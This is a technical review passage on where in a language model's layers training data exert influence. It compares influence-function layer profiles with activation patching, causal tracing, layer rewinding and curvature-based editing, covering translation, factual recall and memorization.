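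To test whether timing matters, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times with the same starting weights and data order. In each run, they multiplied the loss on tokens in induction patterns by four during a different 500-step period. Without this increase, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Starting the increase at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form as early as step 5,000. Starting it at step 0 or 1,000 delayed them or prevented stable heads from forming.

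In Pythia-14M, Chen and colleagues replaced the high-scoring texts in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring texts from earlier or later in training, and all of these worked better than random texts. They varied where in the training data the texts came from but kept the time of training on them fixed, whereas Lee and colleagues varied the time of training. The two findings are therefore compatible, though they seem opposite at first. A repetitive text can be equally useful wherever it occurs in the data, provided the model trains on it when the head is ready to form.

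A layer profile from a single checkpoint can't capture this timing. Lee and colleagues point out a different problem with summing over many checkpoints, as TracIn does. If a text's influence changes sign during training, its early and late contributions can cancel. A layer in which the text first helped and later did harm could then have a total close to zero.

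## Do other methods place the same abilities in the same layers?

Grosse and colleagues' layer profiles are computed from gradients and an approximate curvature. Other researchers have looked for translation, facts and memorized text inside neural networks without using influence scores. They read a model's internal states, copy states from one run into another, or alter the weights and see which abilities the model loses. If these methods placed the same abilities in the same layers, it would be less likely that the profiles are a by-product of the approximation.

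Most of these methods show where a trained model holds or uses information when it runs, whereas a layer contribution concerns changes to the weights. Two methods can therefore give different results for a layer and both be correct, or give similar results for reasons that have little to do with training data.

### Repairing an Italian answer with an English state

The most detailed evidence concerns languages. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same multiple-choice questions in English and other languages. They tested whether the models answered wrongly more often when their internal states differed from those for the English version, and whether supplying the English state corrected the answer.

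To compare the states they defined the Discriminative Alignment Index. They join the question to each of its answer options, run each combination through the model in both languages, and record the state at the last token in a given layer. Call these states $e_i$ for option $i$ in English and $x_i$ for the same option in the other language. The index is 1 if

$$S(e_i, x_i) > S(e_i, x_j) \quad \text{for all } i \neq j$$

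and 0 otherwise, where $S$ is the cosine similarity. In their illustration, "I am a cat. Meow!" should be closer to the French version that ends in "Miaou!" than to the one that ends in "Ouaf!".

A stricter version also requires each matched pair to be more similar than two different options in the same language. Suppose the matched pairs have similarities of 0.82 and 0.80, the mismatched pairs 0.75 and 0.77, and the two English texts 0.90. The ordinary index is 1, but the strict index is 0, because the model separates the languages more sharply than the meanings. At layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9 per cent of Hindi story questions passed the ordinary test, but only 64.9 per cent passed the strict one. Another measure leaves out the options and checks whether a question is closer to its own translation than to any other question in the dataset.

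Ravisankar and colleagues compared questions that a model answered correctly in both English and another language with questions that it answered correctly only in English. Their comparisons cover 24 languages other than English, three models and three tasks: reading comprehension (the Belebele dataset), choosing the end of a story, and judging causes and effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, alignment was more common for the questions answered correctly in both languages in 30 of 33 combinations of language, task and measure.

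Only eight of the 33 differences were statistically significant, five of them for Hindi. Chance alone would produce one or two, so there is probably a real association, but the 33 results are not independent because they reuse many of the same questions.

#### Activation patching

Ravisankar and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the misaligned state caused the wrong answer, which an association can't show. Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They ran the model on an English question that it answered correctly and saved the state at one token in one layer. Then they ran the version of the question that it got wrong, replaced the state at the same place with the saved one, and ran the remaining layers. They did this only in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and only for languages that the model officially supports.

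Llama answered 80.3 per cent of the Belebele questions correctly in English and 69.3 per cent in Italian. It got 148 questions right in English but wrong in Italian, and patching the second-to-last token at layer 14 corrected 68.9 per cent of these.

Some of these repairs might not depend on the question's meaning, since the English state may already contain the letter of the right answer. As a control, the researchers patched in the state from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. They found that 41.2 per cent of the Italian questions changed to the right answer only with the state from the matching English question. A further 27.7 per cent also changed to the right answer with the state from the unrelated question.

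The success of a patch also depends on which token is patched. At the second-to-last token, patches had little effect in the early layers, began working abruptly at layer 14, and worked poorly after about layer 25, presumably because the information that determines the answer had by then moved to the last token. At the last token, the success rate rose sharply from layer 16 and approached 100 per cent at the top. The rise at the very top is trivial, because replacing the final state supplies the model's own English answer.

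Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that misalignment in the middle layers is the main cause of the wrong answers. The patches show that the English state is enough to correct many of them. But a patch at layer 14 carries everything the English run has computed at that token so far, which may include the content of the right option. The Italian run may therefore have represented the passage well and then reasoned about it badly. The unrelated question controls for the letter of the answer but not for its content.

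Successful patching at layer 14 also does not show that that layer's weights produce the relevant information. Lower layers may have produced it at other tokens, and attention may have moved it to the patched token just before layer 14. Patching locates where the information is available, so a training example that improves the model's Italian could still act several layers lower.

### How deep is the middle?

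Earlier studies that Ravisankar and colleagues summarize are broadly consistent with this. When Wendler and others decoded the middle layers of Llama 2 as though they were the last, the model gave more probability to English words than to words in the language of the prompt, and it switched to that language only in layers near the output. Other researchers have proposed that models translate a question into an internal form close to English, solve it there, and sometimes fail when they translate the solution back.

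This is another reason to expect an English training text to help with a Korean query mainly below the top layers. In 2023, Choenni and colleagues used influence to measure how data in one language affect predictions in another. Neither they nor Grosse and colleagues split their scores for this kind of transfer by layer.

"Middle" also covers a wide range of layers. For the Belebele questions, the ordinary alignment index in Llama 3.1 8B peaked between layers 9 and 14, depending on the language, and the strict index peaked between layers 5 and 9. The model has 32 layers, so the strict peaks are in its lower third. The survey *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study of multilingual models in which correlations between languages grew until about three quarters of the way up the network and then declined. If "middle" means everything between the first and last layers, almost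 any result will agree with the translation profiles of Grosse and colleagues.

#### What one can read from each layer

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used the states of each layer as summaries of texts and tested them on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by subject or grouping similar ones. The models included the transformers Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, as well as Mamba, which has a different architecture. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

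They suggest that the last layer is too specialized in predicting the next token, while intermediate layers have discarded surface detail and kept most of the meaning. To measure how much a layer compresses its input, they use an entropy computed from the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between states. If $p_i$ is each eigenvalue's share of the total, the entropy in the simplest case is

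$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With four equal shares, $e^S$ is 4, and the states vary equally along four directions. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, $e^S$ is about 1.2, and the states vary almost entirely along one direction. In models that predict the next token, Skean and colleagues found a pronounced "compression valley" in the middle layers, where $e^S$ dips.

The result doesn't show that a model uses the information researchers can read from its states, since a layer may hold information about a text's subject that no later layer uses. It does suggest another explanation for one of Grosse and colleagues' findings. They found that the influence of texts selected by the middle layers is spread over more tokens, and they connected this with abstraction. But when the entropy within a text is low, its tokens have similar states. An update at any of them would then affect a query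 in a similar way, so the influence would spread over many tokens whether or not the connection between the text and the query was abstract.

#### Why the methods might agree

Studies of states and studies of influence are less independent than they look. With $a'$ for a layer's input on a training text and $\delta'$ for the gradient at its output, as before, a training step changes the layer's output for a new input $a$ in proportion to

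$$\delta' a'^\top a = (a' \cdot a)\,\delta'$$

so the effect is larger when the two inputs are similar. Ravisankar and colleagues measure much the same kind of similarity between English and Italian. If translations of a text have their most similar states in the middle layers, the influence of one on the other should tend to be larger there too, before any correction for curvature.

This makes the agreement between the two methods less surprising, but it also gives a reason to believe it. According to the equation, learning something from an English text could improve an answer in Italian, most of all in the layers where the two languages give the weights similar inputs. The size of the effect also depends on whether the English text pushes the output in a direction that helps the Italian answer, which alignment studies don't measure.

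For translation and other abstract content, work on internal states supports the middle-layer profiles but doesn't replicate them, because it used other models and tasks and didn't involve training texts. A replication would compute influence on these same questions. For the 148 questions that Llama missed in Italian, one could find English training texts that improve the Italian answer and check whether the texts' influence peaks near layer 14.

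### Facts in the lower half, influence in the upper

Simple facts are a harder case because the methods seem to give conflicting results. The main evidence about how models recall facts comes from causal tracing, which Meng and others introduced in 2022 and Hase and colleagues later tested.

Causal tracing is activation patching with a damaged prompt in place of a translated one. Once random noise has scrambled the subject, the researchers restore the undamaged state $v_{t,\ell}$ at one token $t$ and one layer $\ell$. With $\tilde{s}$ for the scrambled subject, $r$ for the rest of the prompt and $o$ for the right answer, the tracing effect is

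$$P(o \mid \tilde{s}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - P(o \mid \tilde{s}, r)$$

Hase and colleagues divide the probability recovered by restoring a state by the total drop that the noise caused. In the Space Needle example, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a state brought it back to 0.4, the effect would be about 43 per cent.

Tracing usually restores several layers at once. Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, and ten in the Space Needle example. With five, a peak at layer 6 means that something in layers 4 to 8 matters. Like the influence profiles, their tracing covered only the MLPs.

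On average, tracing gives the largest effects in early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and others used this to choose which layers of GPT-J to edit. One of their methods edits layer 6 by default, and another edits several layers in the same region. But Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts and found that for many of them the strongest effect was outside layers 4 to 9, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

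GPT-J has 28 layers, so layers 4 to 9 are in its lower third, whereas the influence profiles for simple facts lean towards the upper layers. Calling the traced layers "middle" makes the two results sound closer than they are. Model size probably doesn't explain the gap, because the profiles lean upwards at both 810 million and 52 billion parameters, and GPT-J has 6 billion.

#### Strengthening a fact the model already knows

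Other experiments by Hase and colleagues help explain the disagreement. Their best-known result, that tracing is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, came from replacing a true answer with a false one. A relevant training text doesn't do that, so they also tried erasing a fact, by lowering the probability of the true answer, and amplifying it, by raising that probability further.

Amplification is the closest of these edits to what an influence score estimates, since in both cases the weights change to make the right answer more likely. Tracing hardly predicted where amplification would succeed, though it should have if the layers that carry a fact were the best place to strengthen it. Across all the kinds of edit and four editing methods, the edited layer alone explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variation in success, and the tracing effect explained at most a further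 3.2 per cent.

Tracing did best when the researchers changed the weights to make the model answer correctly despite a scrambled subject in the prompt, which is the situation tracing itself creates. Even then it added only about 3 per cent. They conclude that tracing shows where a running model carries a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene. An influence profile concentrated in the upper layers can therefore be correct for a fact whose tracing effect is strongest near the bottom of the network.

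#### Possible explanations

None of the following explanations has direct experimental support, and more than one may be true.

The two methods may emphasize different stages of recall. Tracing with a scrambled subject is sensitive to the lookup that starts at the subject's last token. The query gradient also includes the position where the model produces the answer. If Grosse and colleagues are right that models process input from the bottom layers up and work out the next word near the top, a text that states the fact would train both stages, and the stage that produces the answer might respond more strongly.

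One could test this by splitting the query gradient by token, as Grosse and colleagues split the training gradient. The two methods would agree after all if the part from the subject's tokens had its influence in the lower layers and the part from the final token in the upper layers.

The stage of training may also matter. Hase and colleagues traced only facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. Once a model reliably completes a fact, another text about it can't improve the lookup much, but it may still change how likely the model is to use one wording over another, such as "the Consumer Price Index" over "the CPI". Influence computed from the final weights would then show the layers where training can still improve the model, and the same text could have acted much lower in the network when the model first learned the fact. Profiles from earlier checkpoints would show whether the influence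 of factual texts moves upwards during training.

Leaving out attention could also make both sets of results incomplete, though it doesn't explain why they differ. According to Geva and colleagues, attention heads in the upper layers extract the answer from the subject's representation. If training on a fact changes those heads, neither an MLP-only profile nor MLP-only tracing will show it.

### Memorized examples

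Researchers disagree even more about memorization. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) attributes this partly to differences in experiments and definitions. Studies of images mostly use mislabelled examples and place memorization in the deeper layers (those nearer the output). Studies of language mostly use facts, and different studies have found lower, middle or final layers crucial. In the paper's own experiments on text classification, layers gradually shifted mislabelled examples towards their wrong class, in a pattern that depended on the task. The deeper layers mattered more for memorizing these examples on tasks where the model generalized better.

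#### Undoing the training of one layer

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested the belief that memorization happens in the last layers. This belief came partly from a study by Baldock and others, who looked for the earliest layer whose state is enough to predict the model's output. For mislabelled images, that layer is near the output.

Maini and colleagues gave 10 per cent of the training images a random wrong label, which a network can predict only by memorizing it. They ran experiments on several image classifiers, including a small vision transformer, to test different meanings of "where" a network memorizes a label.

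The first analysis used gradients, which show how strongly examples push on each layer. Although only one image in ten was mislabelled, these images together pushed about as hard as all the others. No layer received a notably larger share of its push from them. The mislabelled and correctly labelled images also pushed in nearly opposite directions in every layer, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 for most of the time the network was memorizing the wrong labels.

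Next they rewound the finished network one layer at a time, replacing that layer's weights with a copy from earlier in training, and measured how many images the network still classified as before. Rewinding is the closest method in this section to a layer contribution, because it measures how much the output depends on what a layer has learned since a given moment. It needs no gradients or curvature approximation, but it undoes the effect of all the training data at once, so it can't isolate the effect of a single example.

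Until epoch 30, the network predicted fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels in its training data. Yet resetting individual layers, including the last ones, to their weights from before that epoch hardly reduced how many of those labels it predicted. The layers that mattered most differed between architectures but were similar for mislabelled and correctly labelled images. So a memorized label can first become readable near the top of a network without depending on what the top layers learned.

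In another experiment, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only correctly labelled images, keeping the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network went back to predicting nearly all the wrong labels. The retrained layer had never seen those labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce them. The researchers point out that a failure to recover the wrong labels would be harder to interpret, because the retrained layer could have learned a different solution that no longer fits with the others.

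Memorization was more concentrated at the level of units, which are single neurons or single channels of a convolution. Switching off an average of 5.1 units changed the prediction for a mislabelled image, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. But these units were scattered over many layers. A layer profile adds up all the units in a layer, so it could look flat even if each memorized example depended on very few of them.

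Maini and colleagues could also choose where memorization happened. They reserved some units in each layer for particular training images and switched them on only when those images came up. On one dataset, turning off all the reserved units after training reduced accuracy on the wrong labels from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. Evidently, the training example alone doesn't determine where the network stores it.

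These results may not carry over to language models, which memorize passages rather than random labels, but the rewinding test could still be used on them. Pythia's developers have released checkpoints from throughout training, so one could compute the layer profile for a memorized passage, rewind each layer to a checkpoint from before the model learned the passage, and see whether the layers with the largest contributions are the ones whose rewinding destroys recall. Rewinding also removes everything else the layer learned after that checkpoint, so the drop in recall would have to be compared with the drop in performance on ordinary text.

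#### Memorization as a direction within a layer

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated memorization from other abilities by curvature instead of depth. They applied K-FAC, the predecessor of the approximation used to compute the influence profiles, to the MLP matrices of the open model OLMo 2 7B.

Earlier work had found that the loss on a memorized example curves sharply, because a small change to the right weights destroys the recall. Merullo and colleagues argue that the directions used for memorization have low curvature when averaged over many texts. Suppose a memorized passage has a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other text uses. Over 1,000 texts, that averages to only 0.1, while a direction that every text uses with a curvature of 5 still averages 5. Low average curvature should therefore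 mark directions that only a few texts need.

To test this, they wrote each weight matrix as a sum of components, one for each pair of eigenvectors from the two K-FAC factors. They kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60 per cent of the total, and set the rest to zero. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of 32. A search over early, intermediate and deep layers had shown that these layers were the best to edit.

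Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9 per cent of a set of memorized passages from its training data and the same share of a set of historical quotations. Afterwards it could recite 3.4 and 16.1 per cent. Other abilities suffered much less:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---:|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts from memory | 74–86% |
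| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The layers that Merullo and colleagues edited are in the upper third of the model, where Grosse and colleagues also found more of the influence for famous quotations. This gives some support to the Grosse profile, using a different model and an intervention on the weights. But the search picked the layers where the edit worked best, and the edit shows only that recitation depends on them. If reciting a passage takes a chain of steps at different depths, breaking any one of them can stop it. Eichin and colleagues zeroed individual weights in Pythia-1B and found evidence pointing to the lower layers instead. Merullo and colleagues think memorization is probably spread widely, and in a vision transformer their edit worked best on the first and last layers together.

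Their result also affects how to read an influence profile, because the curvature correction enlarges contributions from low-curvature directions, which recitation uses. Under the damping rule of Grosse and colleagues, a direction with a tenth of a layer's mean curvature counts about 25 times as much as one with five times the mean. If the upper layers have more of their memorized text in low-curvature directions than the lower layers do, the correction would shift the profiles for quotations towards the upper layers. Merullo and colleagues found that memorized and ordinary text separate more strongly in some layers than in others, which makes this shift possible but doesn't show how large it would be.

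Depth and curvature differ in how they group arithmetic with other abilities. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the influence for mathematics problems is in the middle layers, as it is for translation but not for quotations. In the edited OLMo model, arithmetic behaves more like recitation than reasoning. On a problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before the edit and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260.

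These findings are compatible if solving a word problem takes both general reasoning and specialized knowledge of arithmetic. A profile for the whole solution adds the two together. Since the query's log-probability is a sum over the completion's tokens, one could compute separate profiles for the tokens that set out the steps and those that give the results of the arithmetic. If influence on the results fell more in the upper layers, as it does for quotations, the middle-layer profile for mathematics would mostly reflect the reasoning.
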